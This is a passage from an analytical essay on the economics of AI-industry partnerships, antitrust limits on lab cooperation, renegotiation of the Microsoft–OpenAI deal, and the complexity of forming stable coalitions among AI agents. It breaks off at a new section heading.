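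Das Varma and De Stefano (2022), in *Entry Deterrence, Concentration, and Merger Policy*, add that a merger ends free riding between the merging firms and can increase the profit they have to protect. They warn that past entry into a market may be a poor guide to what will happen after a merger.

### Cloud partnerships and compute commitments

The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines how cloud companies and AI developers share scarce compute. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. By public accounts, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The cloud companies received equity and some rights to revenue, and the developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investors'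 clouds. Anthropic reportedly committed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years.

One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and referred to "hoarding behavior". In 2023, a cloud company admitted it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing power but couldn't commit to long contracts. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it published the report, warned that such partnerships could deprive startups of key inputs.

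None of this shows that anyone left chips idle to block a competitor. A developer that fears a shortage will reserve more chips than it currently needs, and this affects a startup in the same way as deliberate blocking. The staff didn't assess whether any company had broken the law, and the companies' evidence ends in September 2024.

The report gives stronger evidence that the partnerships made it hard for developers to leave. OpenAI was apparently still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after they announced their partnership. Amazon and Google offer their AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips has to rewrite some of its software if it switches. The difficulty of switching makes a developer's outside option worse, which makes the partnership more stable even if it is no longer the best use of the developer's money.

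The FTC has continued to investigate Microsoft. In February, Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that the agency had sent demands for information to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. It was asking whether Microsoft made its software harder to use on other clouds and how it bundled AI into its products. In October, the Justice Department was asking whether buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion would let NVIDIA control a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

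*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an essay on antitrust, predicts that AI providers that compete with their own customers will exclude them mainly by giving them worse access or steering users elsewhere, rather than by refusing to serve them. A provider might offer generous terms until other companies depend on its models, then tighten those terms. The essay's companion paper, also called *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), models when this would be profitable. It assumes one dominant provider, but acknowledges that three major providers were selling access to businesses in April 2026. A customer that gets worse terms from one of the three can threaten to switch to another.

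### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, counted more than 40 members, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and the security company CrowdStrike.

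Singh argues that the project could amount to an illegal collective refusal to deal. Google can secure its browser before competing browser makers get the same chance, and CrowdStrike has a tool that smaller security companies lack. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were absent, and Anthropic's criteria for choosing members were unclear. Members also exchange technical information and best practices. This could make them less inclined to compete, and the practices could become standards that newcomers struggle to meet. Singh suspects that security may be partly a pretext, and points out that OpenAI once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release but later released it with little resulting harm.

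The argument for the restriction is that attackers could have used the same model, and giving it to defenders first lets them repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Anthropic said the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so repairs would protect many people outside the project. Glasswing may therefore help the public while harming the members' competitors.

Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access and admitted Google, a competitor, so exclusion seems unlikely to have been its main motive. The charge of a collective refusal also depends on who chose the members. If Anthropic alone chose them, the project looks more like a company choosing its customers, which US law generally allows.

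The head start was fairly short. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence found that Mythos was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. These findings support keeping Mythos from attackers, but also suggest that members may have gained less than Singh fears.

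Singh recommends that Glasswing's members ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department quickly cleared several joint efforts to supply medicines and protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. A review could limit how long members have exclusive access to the model and stop them from using it to improve their commercial products.

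### When labs may lawfully cooperate

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them.

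A joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the risk depends on how the labs arrange it:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself to pause, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have made no agreement |
| Each lab contracts with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one lab's failed test can still stop another's work |
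| The labs agree with each other to pause | High, because a court may treat the agreement as illegal per se |

Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but they also help prove that the labs have an agreement. A signed pact is therefore legally riskier than the restraint Fudenberg and Koh model, in which each firm watches its rival and responds. Even that restraint carries some risk if the labs publicly invite each other to slow down, because the consumers suing four of them over an alleged slowdown pact base their case on the companies' public statements.

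Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who have no dealings with the labs. A lab's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

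Exchanging safety research is less legally risky than pausing together, though it can become unlawful if labs also reveal commercially sensitive plans. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models in 2025, and suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from including unreleased ones. He also warns that OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI and help it instead could be unlawful once the two companies agreed on the details.

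Felstead's proposals vary in how much they would permit:

- Congress could amend a law that protects joint research ventures, which currently excludes agreements to restrict output, so that it covers temporary and reviewable pauses in response to specific dangers.
- It could exempt exchanges of information about AI risks, as it already does for cybersecurity threats.
- The Justice Department and FTC could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
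- Congress could require developers to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold. They would then be obeying the law instead of making an agreement.

The two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. Business and legal opinion was still unsettled in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection or fell within existing law.

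### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration suspects that the companies want to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks.

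A rule can benefit an incumbent even if it costs every developer the same amount. In the quantity-setting market, a lone incumbent earns 0.25, and two firms earn 0.111 each. If an entrant must spend 0.08 to get started, it expects to make 0.031, so it enters. If a safety rule also costs each firm 0.04, the entrant would lose money, so it stays out and the incumbent makes 0.21 instead of 0.111. Salop and Scheffman gave mandatory product standards as an example of a cheap way to exclude competitors.

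Companies can also lobby for such rules together. Das Varma and De Stefano note that US antitrust law generally protects businesses that petition the government, even for measures that restrict competition. Labs could therefore ask Congress for a mandatory pause that they couldn't lawfully agree on among themselves.

A rule that protects incumbents may still be necessary. The entrant in the example might add to the risk of a disaster that would harm people who aren't its customers, and the calculation leaves those people out. A legislature can also make entry easier by exempting small developers or paying for their safety tests. If the rule applied only to the incumbent, the entrant would enter the market and the incumbent's profit would fall to 0.071. An incumbent that still supported the rule would give better evidence of its sincerity. However, an exemption is dangerous if small developers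 can build dangerous models.

A slowdown that binds only its members is a poor way to exclude outsiders, because it gives them a chance to catch up. The members gain protection only if outsiders also have to slow down or can't get the chips they need to continue. Ferguson's concern about combining an exemption with new regulation therefore has some merit. But a safety pact may need the same combination, because outsiders that keep racing can undo its benefits. The companies' request is consistent with either motive, excluding competitors or improving safety. The terms would be better evidence of motive, especially whether newcomers could join on equal conditions and whether the government or the incumbents would set the standards.

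### Evidence that entrants can still get in

Anthropic was an entrant in 2021, and Google and Amazon later supplied it with money and computing power while developing their own models. They acted like an incumbent that sells idle computing power to an entrant. Owning a stake in the entrant makes such a sale more attractive, because the seller recovers part of what it loses to the new competition. The stake also gives the seller some influence over the entrant.

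Open-weight models are only months behind the best public ones and let newcomers build products without paying for a frontier training run. Large commitments can also turn out smaller than they appear. According to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), NVIDIA signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but ended up taking a $30 billion stake.

Growing supply makes exclusion more expensive unless an entrant's needs grow just as fast. If the 100 units of compute become 120 and nothing else changes, the three incumbents have to leave 35 units idle to keep the entrant out. They would give up, because they would be spending $35 billion to protect $24 billion. But if a competitive model now takes 50 units instead of 30, leaving 15 idle is enough again. Extra chips therefore most help developers that can compete without matching the largest training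 runs, and may do little for those that can't.

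## Renegotiation when capabilities grow fast

AI developers improve quickly and at different rates, so what each could get by leaving a pool keeps changing. A division that satisfies everyone this year may give someone a reason to leave next year.

Suppose labs A and B make 10 a year together and could make 3 each alone. Working together creates a surplus of 4, and if they split it evenly they get 5 each. A year later they make 12 together, but A has improved faster and could now make 7 alone. The surplus has shrunk to 2, and an even split gives A 8 and B 4. B is worse off than before, although the partnership earns more. If B could now make 6 alone, the labs would make 13 apart and only 12 together, so the partnership would end.

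Fast growth destabilizes the coalition when one lab outgrows the other, or when both outgrow their need for a partner. If the joint value and both outside options had all doubled, each lab would get 10 instead of 5, and neither would have a new reason to renegotiate.

### Hold-up

B can also lose out when nobody's outside option changes. Suppose that in the first year B could spend 4 on adapting its data centres to A's models. The adaptation would raise the joint value from 10 to 16 but would be useless to anyone else. An even split of the surplus would then give B 8 instead of 5. B would be spending 4 to gain 3, so it doesn't invest, even though the pair would be better off by 2.

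Economists call it hold-up when one partner makes an investment that is worth little outside the partnership and the other then demands part of the return. A developer takes this risk when it rewrites its software for chips available in only one company's cloud. A contract could protect the partner that invested, but only if the other could not reopen it.

### A core that lasts

The ordinary core can miss these problems because it compares totals at the outset. In the two years when A's outside option rises from 3 to 7 while B's stays at 3, a plan might give A 5 each year, and B 5 and then 7. Over both years A gets 10, the same as it could make alone, and B gets 12 instead of 6, so neither gains by leaving at the start. But when the second year begins, A would get only 5 by staying and could make 7 alone, so it leaves.

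The time-consistent core contains only the plans that no group would want to abandon at any date, counting just the payoffs still to come. In this example, A must get between 7 and 9 in the second year. The labs have more freedom in the first year, when they can pay B extra to make up for its smaller share later.

*On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* (Lehrer and Scarsini, 2012) defines a stable core along these lines for games in which today's division affects what groups can earn tomorrow. In the paper's example, firms must spend part of their income on maintaining their technology, so a well-paid firm is more productive in the next period. Similarly, a lab that gets most of a pool's chips this year would bargain from a stronger position next year. The credible core is looser because it ignores a group's threat to leave if some of the group's members would then have a credible reason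 to break away from it.

Lehrer and Scarsini assume a group that leaves the coalition can never return. They also don't model what the remaining players do, which is a serious omission for competing labs because a lab's payoff after leaving depends on whether its former partners stay together.

### The commitment problem

A partner that foresees a bad renegotiation may refuse to join. Suppose B is a cloud company that could develop its own models. If it stays out, it makes 3 in the first year and 7 in the second, while A makes 3 in each. If B joins, it gives up developing its own models, and the outside options in the second year are 7 for A and 3 for B. B then gets 5 in the first year and 4 in the second, for a total of 9, compared with 10 if it stays out.

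Companies A and B would make 22 over two years as partners and 16 apart, so both could gain from a partnership. A could promise B 6 in the second year, but by then A could threaten to leave, and B would settle for 4. B knows this in advance, so it can't rely on the promise.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this a commitment problem and uses it to explain why states may fight when a peaceful deal would suit both better. The problem can arise when a side would have reason to break the deal later and no authority could stop it, even if neither side is mistaken about the other's strength or intentions.

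Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be before bargaining fails. The rising side can hand over everything available now, but for the future it can credibly promise only what exceeds its own outside option. A could give B at most 15, with all 10 in the first year and 5 in the second. B wants only 10, so a first-year payment of slightly more than 1 on top of its equal share would persuade it to join. If B could make more than 15 by staying out, no credible offer from A would be enough. In general, bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from reaching a deal.

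For two states in a dispute over territory, let d be the fraction of its value that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the coming rise in one state's chance of winning. If both states are patient, the declining state attacks before the shift when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys 20% of the value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points between one round of bargaining and the next is enough to cause war. A single rise of 30 points would therefore lead to war, but three rises of 10 points, each in a separate round, would not.

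*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. Powell's condition gives some reason to doubt this for nuclear powers, because no shift in the odds is large enough to justify a war that would destroy at least half of what is at stake. But sabotaging a rival's data centres would destroy much less, so the condition could still hold for sabotage.

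### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have renegotiated their partnership repeatedly as both companies' alternatives have changed. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had little revenue and needed far more computing power than it could afford, so it had a poor outside option. Microsoft later invested billions more and obtained rights to OpenAI's technology. Those rights did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. Microsoft was therefore exposed to hold-up, because it could lose some of its rights by OpenAI's decision after paying for the research.

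By January 2025, Oracle and SoftBank were ready to build data centres for OpenAI through the Stargate project. OpenAI no longer depended on one supplier, and Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to provide new capacity for a right of first refusal.

*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) describes larger changes that the companies made in October 2025. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI could now develop some products with other companies, and Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners, so the deal improved both companies' outside options.

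It also weakened OpenAI's power to use the AGI clause against Microsoft. An independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even for models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-share payments would last only until the panel verified AGI.

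Microsoft and OpenAI both had more alternatives by the next revision, in April 2026. Microsoft had agreed to invest in Anthropic. It had also added Anthropic's Claude models to parts of its Copilot assistant (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*). OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds, and the new terms let it sell all its products on any cloud, though they normally launch first on Azure (OpenAI, 2026, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

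Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap. Reaching AGI would no longer end these payments, because they don't depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft had its own frontier models by June.

These changes broadly fit the theory. As the companies found alternatives, they gave each other more freedom to use them, but stayed together because the partnership was still valuable. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter ending in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) covered an analysis that found OpenAI accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's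 AI revenue. Microsoft can replace OpenAI's models more easily than it can replace OpenAI as a customer.

Other causes explain some of the terms better. In October 2025, OpenAI wanted Microsoft's support for restructuring as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. This gave Microsoft bargaining power unrelated to either company's models. Ending exclusivity may also have increased the total value to the two companies, since OpenAI could reach customers on other clouds and Microsoft, as an owner, would share in OpenAI's growth. The FTC was also investigating Microsoft's cloud business, which gave Microsoft another reason to give up exclusivity.

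It is hard to tell who gained most in April because so many terms changed at once. Microsoft's shares fell by about 3% on the news, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Investors may have thought Microsoft had given up more than it received, but one day's share prices are weak evidence.

### Coalitions without binding promises

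*Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies players who can't make binding promises, unlike Microsoft and OpenAI, which can take each other to court. In the simplest version, a group with more than half the players' total power can expel everyone else, and its members divide the gains in proportion to their power. But the remaining players can then expel one another by the same rule.

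Players foresee this, so they join only a group that will not later expel any of its members. If several such groups could win, the one with the least total power forms, because its members get the largest shares. If there is no such group, everyone stays.

| Players' powers | Who survives |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three |
| 3, 4, 8 | 8 alone |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 8, 10 | 3, 8 and 10 |

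With powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two players could expel the third. But the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker one refuses to take part. The player with 3 survives because the player with 4 needs protection from the player with 5.

The three players can expel a fourth with a power of 10, even though it is stronger than any of them, because their combined power is 12. They can also trust one another afterwards, since none of them could safely join a pair against the third.

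If the player with power 5 grows to 8 and there is no fourth player, it has more power than the other two combined and rules alone. The threshold is 7. Doubling the power of all three players would not have changed the outcome.

Growth from 5 to 8 has a different effect when the player with 10 is present. The three smaller players can no longer work together, because the player with 8 would expel the other two once they had won. Instead, the player with 8 forms a coalition with the players that have 3 and 10, and they expel the player with 4, whose power hasn't changed. The growing player's share also falls, from 5/12 (42%) to 8/21 (38%). It would have done better not to grow, or to find a way to reassure its old allies.

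The 2008 model keeps each player's power fixed, but it suggests what might happen if players could see growth coming. Suppose everyone knows that the player with 5 units of power will soon have 8. The players with 3 and 4 could expel it now, but the player with 4 would then expel the player with 3. Because the player with 4 can't credibly promise not to, the player with 3 refuses to join it, preferring to survive for another year, and the rising player then takes over. In Powell's model, by contrast, a commitment problem leads a declining state to attack a rising one.

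Rapid, uneven growth can suddenly end a balance between several players. Small changes in power may have no effect for a while, and then one more leaves a single survivor or turns former allies against each other. A balance is safer when no player is close to having as much power as all the others combined, and when the players grow at similar rates.

### Whether power adds up

These results depend on a coalition's power being the sum of its members' powers. That is roughly true of chips, although developers lose some capacity when they combine different types of chip or distant data centres. It is much less true of models. Two labs with similar models don't together have a model twice as good, and a weak lab may add almost nothing to a strong one.

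The three players with a combined strength of 12 can beat the player with 10 only if they keep at least five sixths of that strength when they work together. If incompatible systems and duplicated research waste more than a sixth of it, the player with 10 rules alone. A leading lab could therefore be safe from an alliance whose members have more chips in total. But labs with complementary skills might defeat a leader that has more chips than all of them combined.

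Labs also usually can't force one another out of the industry. A lab that loses its partners still has its staff and its models, and a state with nuclear weapons can prevent its own removal at almost any level of AI capability.

The model would fit a consortium that shared a data centre, gave members votes in proportion to the chips they supplied, and let a majority expel the rest. To protect its members, the consortium might require 60% of the votes for an expulsion. With powers of 3, 4 and 8, this stops the largest member from expelling the others alone, because it has only 53% of the votes. But with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the rule lets the members with 4 and 5 expel the third safely, because the larger of them would then have only 56% of the remaining votes, too few to expel the other. A rule that makes partners safer from each other can therefore make it easier for them to exclude someone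 else. Requiring unanimous consent, including from the member under threat, would avoid this.

### Making a deal last

Partners can renegotiate more often, so that less changes between one deal and the next. In Powell's model, several small shifts in power can pass peacefully when one large shift would not. Slower AI development would help for the same reason. But short contracts make hold-up worse, because a company won't build a data centre for a customer that can demand new terms in three months. It makes sense to combine long commitments for specialised investments with shorter ones for everything else. For example, OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure remains useful to Microsoft even if the two companies' other terms change.

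A partner can also take an ownership stake in the other. Suppose B owns 27% of A, about what Microsoft held in OpenAI after the October 2025 deal. When A's outside option rises to 7, B would receive 1.89 of that if A left, so an even split of the surplus gives A 6.11 and B 5.89, instead of 8 and 4. In the two-year example, B would get 11.7 by joining, more than the 10 it could make by staying out, and A would get 10.3 instead of 6.

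An equity stake in the other partner compensates one that falls behind, but it doesn't keep the partners together once they can make more apart. Courts will enforce a stake, while they might not enforce a vague promise to be generous later. New investors can dilute it, however. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft would have held 32.5% of the company. States can't hold shares in each other, though they could jointly own a data centre or a research project.

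Finally, partners can agree in advance how the terms will change as capabilities grow. A contract could raise A's share gradually as its models improve on agreed tests, so the partners avoid a new dispute each year. A single threshold gives each side more reason to argue about whether A has reached it. The AGI clause had this defect. The companies first let a panel decide whether AGI had been reached, then stopped making revenue payments depend on that decision.

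Even a gradual scale needs tests that A can't manipulate. A will train for the test if a higher score brings it a larger share, and may hide what its models can do if a higher score brings new obligations. A capability score also isn't the same as an outside option, which depends on chips, customers and other possible partners. Microsoft's outside option improved when it gained access to Anthropic's models and built its own, and no test of OpenAI's models would have measured that.

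## Finding and checking stable coalitions among AI agents

Companies can take months to renegotiate a partnership, so an unstable one may last for a while just because leaving is slow. AI agents could agree to share data or divide up a job in seconds, and leave just as quickly. If the core is empty, they could cycle through offers and counter-offers thousands of times a day. In *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999) expected software agents to be better than people at finding profitable short-term coalitions when there are many possibilities to compare.

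But there can be too many possibilities even for software to search. Agents may then miss a division that nobody would want to abandon, or fail to notice that they could do better by leaving.

### Searching for the best grouping

Coalition structure generation is the search for the most valuable way to divide agents into groups. If merging two groups never loses value, the answer is simply to put everyone in one group. Sandholm and colleagues give several reasons why merging might lose value, including communication overhead and antitrust penalties. A large group may also lack the time to work out a good joint plan, which matters most for agents that have to act quickly.

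Three agents can group themselves in 5 ways: all together, all apart, or with any one of them working alone while the other two pair up. Ten agents have 115,975 possible groupings and 20 have about 52 trillion. If Z(n, k) is the number of ways to divide n agents into k groups, then

Z(n, k) = k · Z(n − 1, k) + Z(n − 1, k − 1),

because a new agent either joins one of k existing groups or starts its own. For four agents, this gives 1 + 7 + 6 + 1 = 15 groupings.

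There are far fewer possible groups of agents than ways to divide all the agents into groups. Twenty agents can form only about a million different groups, so dynamic programming saves a lot of work by finding the best way to organise each group once and reusing the answer.

Suppose agents A, B, C and D each make 2 alone. A and B make 7 as a pair, C and D make 5, and any other pair makes 3. Any three agents make 8 together, and all four make 11.

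1. Start with the pairs. A and B do better together, with 7 instead of 4, and so do C and D, with 5 instead of 4. Every other pair does better apart, so its best total is 4.
2. Use these totals for groups of three. A, B and C make 8 as one group but 9 if C works alone, and the same is true of A, B and D. The other two trios do best as single groups, with 8.
3. Compare the 11 that all four make together with the seven ways of cutting them into two parts, using the best total for each part. The best cut puts A and B on one side and C and D on the other, for a total of 12.

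The number of steps grows as 3ⁿ, where n is the number of agents, because each agent can be in the first part of a cut, in the second part, or outside the group. For 20 agents, that is about 3.5 billion steps instead of 52 trillion.

Björklund, Husfeldt and Koivisto (2009) found a method based on inclusion–exclusion that takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps for n agents when the values are small whole numbers. It counts groupings instead of comparing them. For every subset of the agents, it counts the lists of k groups that use only agents in that subset, and records each list's total size and total value. Adding some counts and subtracting others cancels every list that leaves an agent out. A remaining list with a total size of n must include each agent exactly once, so it is a valid grouping. The answer is the highest total value among these valid groupings. The running time also rises with the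 size of the values, so the method loses its advantage when they are large or need many decimal places.

Agents that can't search every possible grouping can still find one worth at least 1/n of the optimum, where n is the number of agents, provided no group has a negative value. Sandholm and colleagues arrange the groupings in levels by how many groups they contain. The agents need to search only the two lowest levels, which contain the grand coalition and every division into two groups, 2ⁿ⁻¹ groupings in all. Every possible group appears in at least one of these groupings, so the best of them is worth at least as much as the most valuable group. The optimal grouping has at most n groups, so it is worth at most n times as much as that group.

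For 20 agents, this means checking 524,288 groupings, about a hundred-millionth of the total, but it guarantees only 5% of the best value. The result can be that poor if each agent produces a value of 1 alone and nothing in a group, because the search then finds a total of 1 when 20 is possible. Checking one more grouping, with every agent alone, doubles the guarantee to 10%. In *Minimum Search to Establish Worst-Case Guarantees in Coalition Structure Generation*, Rahwan later found the smallest search needed for any other guarantee.

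Newer exact algorithms are faster but still slow down sharply as agents are added. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) combines dynamic programming with a search that skips groupings that can't beat the best one so far. The dynamic programming part took 1.7 seconds for 20 agents and just under an hour for 27. The time nearly tripled with each extra agent, and at that rate 40 agents would take about 170 years.

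*A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) presents SALDAE, an algorithm that can handle thousands of agents by repeatedly merging and splitting groups, but isn't guaranteed to find the best grouping.

In *Cooperative Integer Programming Games*, Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın (2026) study players who pool their budgets to pay for indivisible projects. Calculating even one group's value can be hard in this setting. Their method found the best grouping, with proof, for up to 16 players. With 30 players, it came within 1% of the best possible total after calculating the values of 766 of about a billion possible groups. It also ensures that no part of a group would gain by breaking away, although members of different groups might still gain by joining up.

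### Three questions about the core

Agents that have found the best grouping still have to divide the proceeds. They can ask whether a proposed division is in the core, whether the core is empty, and what a stable division would be. One of these questions can be easy to answer even when another is hard.

The difficulty depends on how the agents describe the game. If they list the value of every coalition, they can answer all three questions in a reasonable time relative to the list's length. But the list has about a million entries for 20 agents and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Greco, Malizia and colleagues therefore consider the problem easy only in an artificial sense (*On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set*, 2008). The results below concern games with much shorter descriptions.

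*On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994) describes a game by giving each pair of agents a value, which can be negative if the two get in each other's way. A group is worth the sum of the pairs inside it. Suppose the value is 4 for A and B, 3 for B and C, and −4 for A and C. All three make 3 together, but A and B make 4 without C, so no way of dividing the 3 is stable, which means the core is empty. If the value for A and C is −2 instead, the total is 5, and giving A 1, B 3.5 and C 0.5 is stable.

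This division gives each agent half the value of every pair it belongs to, which in these games is the Shapley value. Deng and Papadimitriou prove that if any division is stable, this one is. The agents can calculate it with simple arithmetic, but they may be unable to tell whether it is stable. When pairs can have negative values, deciding whether a given division is outside the core is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether the core is empty. A proof of either is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If no pair has a negative value, the game is convex, so the core is never empty and agents can quickly test any division.

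Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* studies games in which merging groups never loses value, and describes each one by listing only the coalitions that make more than their parts would separately. Testing whether a division is stable is always easy in these games, because agents need only check that none of the listed coalitions would gain by leaving. But determining whether any stable division exists is NP-complete, with or without side payments, because the agents must first work out the most they could all make together.

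If agents already know what the grand coalition can achieve, they can quickly find a stable division or show that there is none. However, the problem stays NP-complete if only the grand coalition can make side payments. The members of a running pool know roughly what it earns, so the difficulty of finding a stable division should matter more before a pool forms than afterwards.

Some agents can't make side payments, perhaps because their operators have fixed their shares in advance. If each agent cares only about who is in its own group, the game is hedonic. *Finding Core Members of Cooperative Games Using Agent-Based Modeling* (Vernon-Bido and Collins, 2021) gives the example of three students looking for a flatmate. A prefers B to C, B prefers C to A, and C prefers A to B, and nobody wants to live alone or with both of the others. Whichever pair moves in together, one of them would rather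 live with the third student, who would accept.

Woeginger (2012), in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, reports Ballester's finding that determining whether a hedonic game has a stable grouping is NP-complete for suitable descriptions of the agents' preferences. According to *Individual-based stability in hedonic games depending on the best or worst players* (2011), the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even when each agent judges a group only by its worst member. Splitting each group's revenue equally, as in Tang and colleagues' data exchanges, prevents cycles like the students' because all members of a group value it equally.

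In the data exchanges that Song and colleagues study, a stable exchange always exists if gains are concave and losses convex, but finding one is PPAD-hard. As with finding a Nash equilibrium, no known method is always fast. The problem remains PPAD-hard even if only groups up to a fixed size can leave. When groups of any size can leave, checking whether a given exchange is stable is also hard, even if gains are proportional to the data received. Without the conditions on gains and losses, it is NP-hard to determine whether a stable exchange exists.

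Finding a stable way to divide the gains is much easier when resources can be split into any amounts and a group's best plan is the solution to a linear program. Owen showed in 1975 that the members can price each resource at what one more unit would add to the total gains, then pay each member for the resources it contributes. No group then gains by leaving. Lee and colleagues point out that this method fails when projects are indivisible, such as a large training run.

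### Does hardness protect a coalition?

These results might seem to make coalitions safer, since members won't leave for a better deal if nobody can find one. Deng and Papadimitriou treat computational complexity as a limit on how far realistic agents can reason.

But the results concern the worst cases as the number of agents grows. Six frontier developers can form only 63 coalitions and be divided into coalitions in only 203 ways, so searching through the options is easy and the hard part is estimating what each coalition would be worth. Defections by small groups are easy to find even among many agents. A hundred agents contain about 4.1 million groups of up to four, and a program could check them all if it could value each one quickly. This check would miss larger blocking coalitions, but those are harder to organise.

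Typical cases may also be much easier than the worst ones. Song and colleagues tested their method on simulated exchanges of road-delay data among up to 27 agents, and considered only whether groups of three would leave. In the slowest case with 27 agents, the search for a nearly stable exchange took two minutes, but listing what the groups could achieve took 2.7 hours.

Vernon-Bido and Collins simulated agents that tried simple changes, such as merging two groups or removing a member, and accepted those that benefited everyone in the new group. The agents reached a stable grouping in over 90% of games with up to nine players. This was a fairly easy test, because every group split its earnings equally and a stable grouping always existed.

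Better methods can also find deals that earlier ones missed. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) reports finding the best grouping of 27 agents in 0.175% of the time the fastest previous algorithm needed. A coalition that lasts only because its members haven't found a better deal could therefore break up after a software update. The risk is greatest when agents differ in ability, since a stronger agent may spot a profitable defection the others didn't foresee and offer it only to the members it needs.

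Because stable divisions are hard to find, a coalition is also more likely to start with an unstable one. If a few members later discover a better deal, even by luck, they can easily check that it benefits each of them.

Better search can also help hold a coalition together. Riley, Atkinson and colleagues (2016), in *A Synergy Coalition Group based Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Coalition Formation*, look for both the best grouping of agents and the division of payoffs that keeps everyone in with the smallest fine per departing agent. AI agents could pay a deposit to cover the fine. They could also agree to give notice before leaving, which would slow the cycle of offers.

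### Agents with several identities

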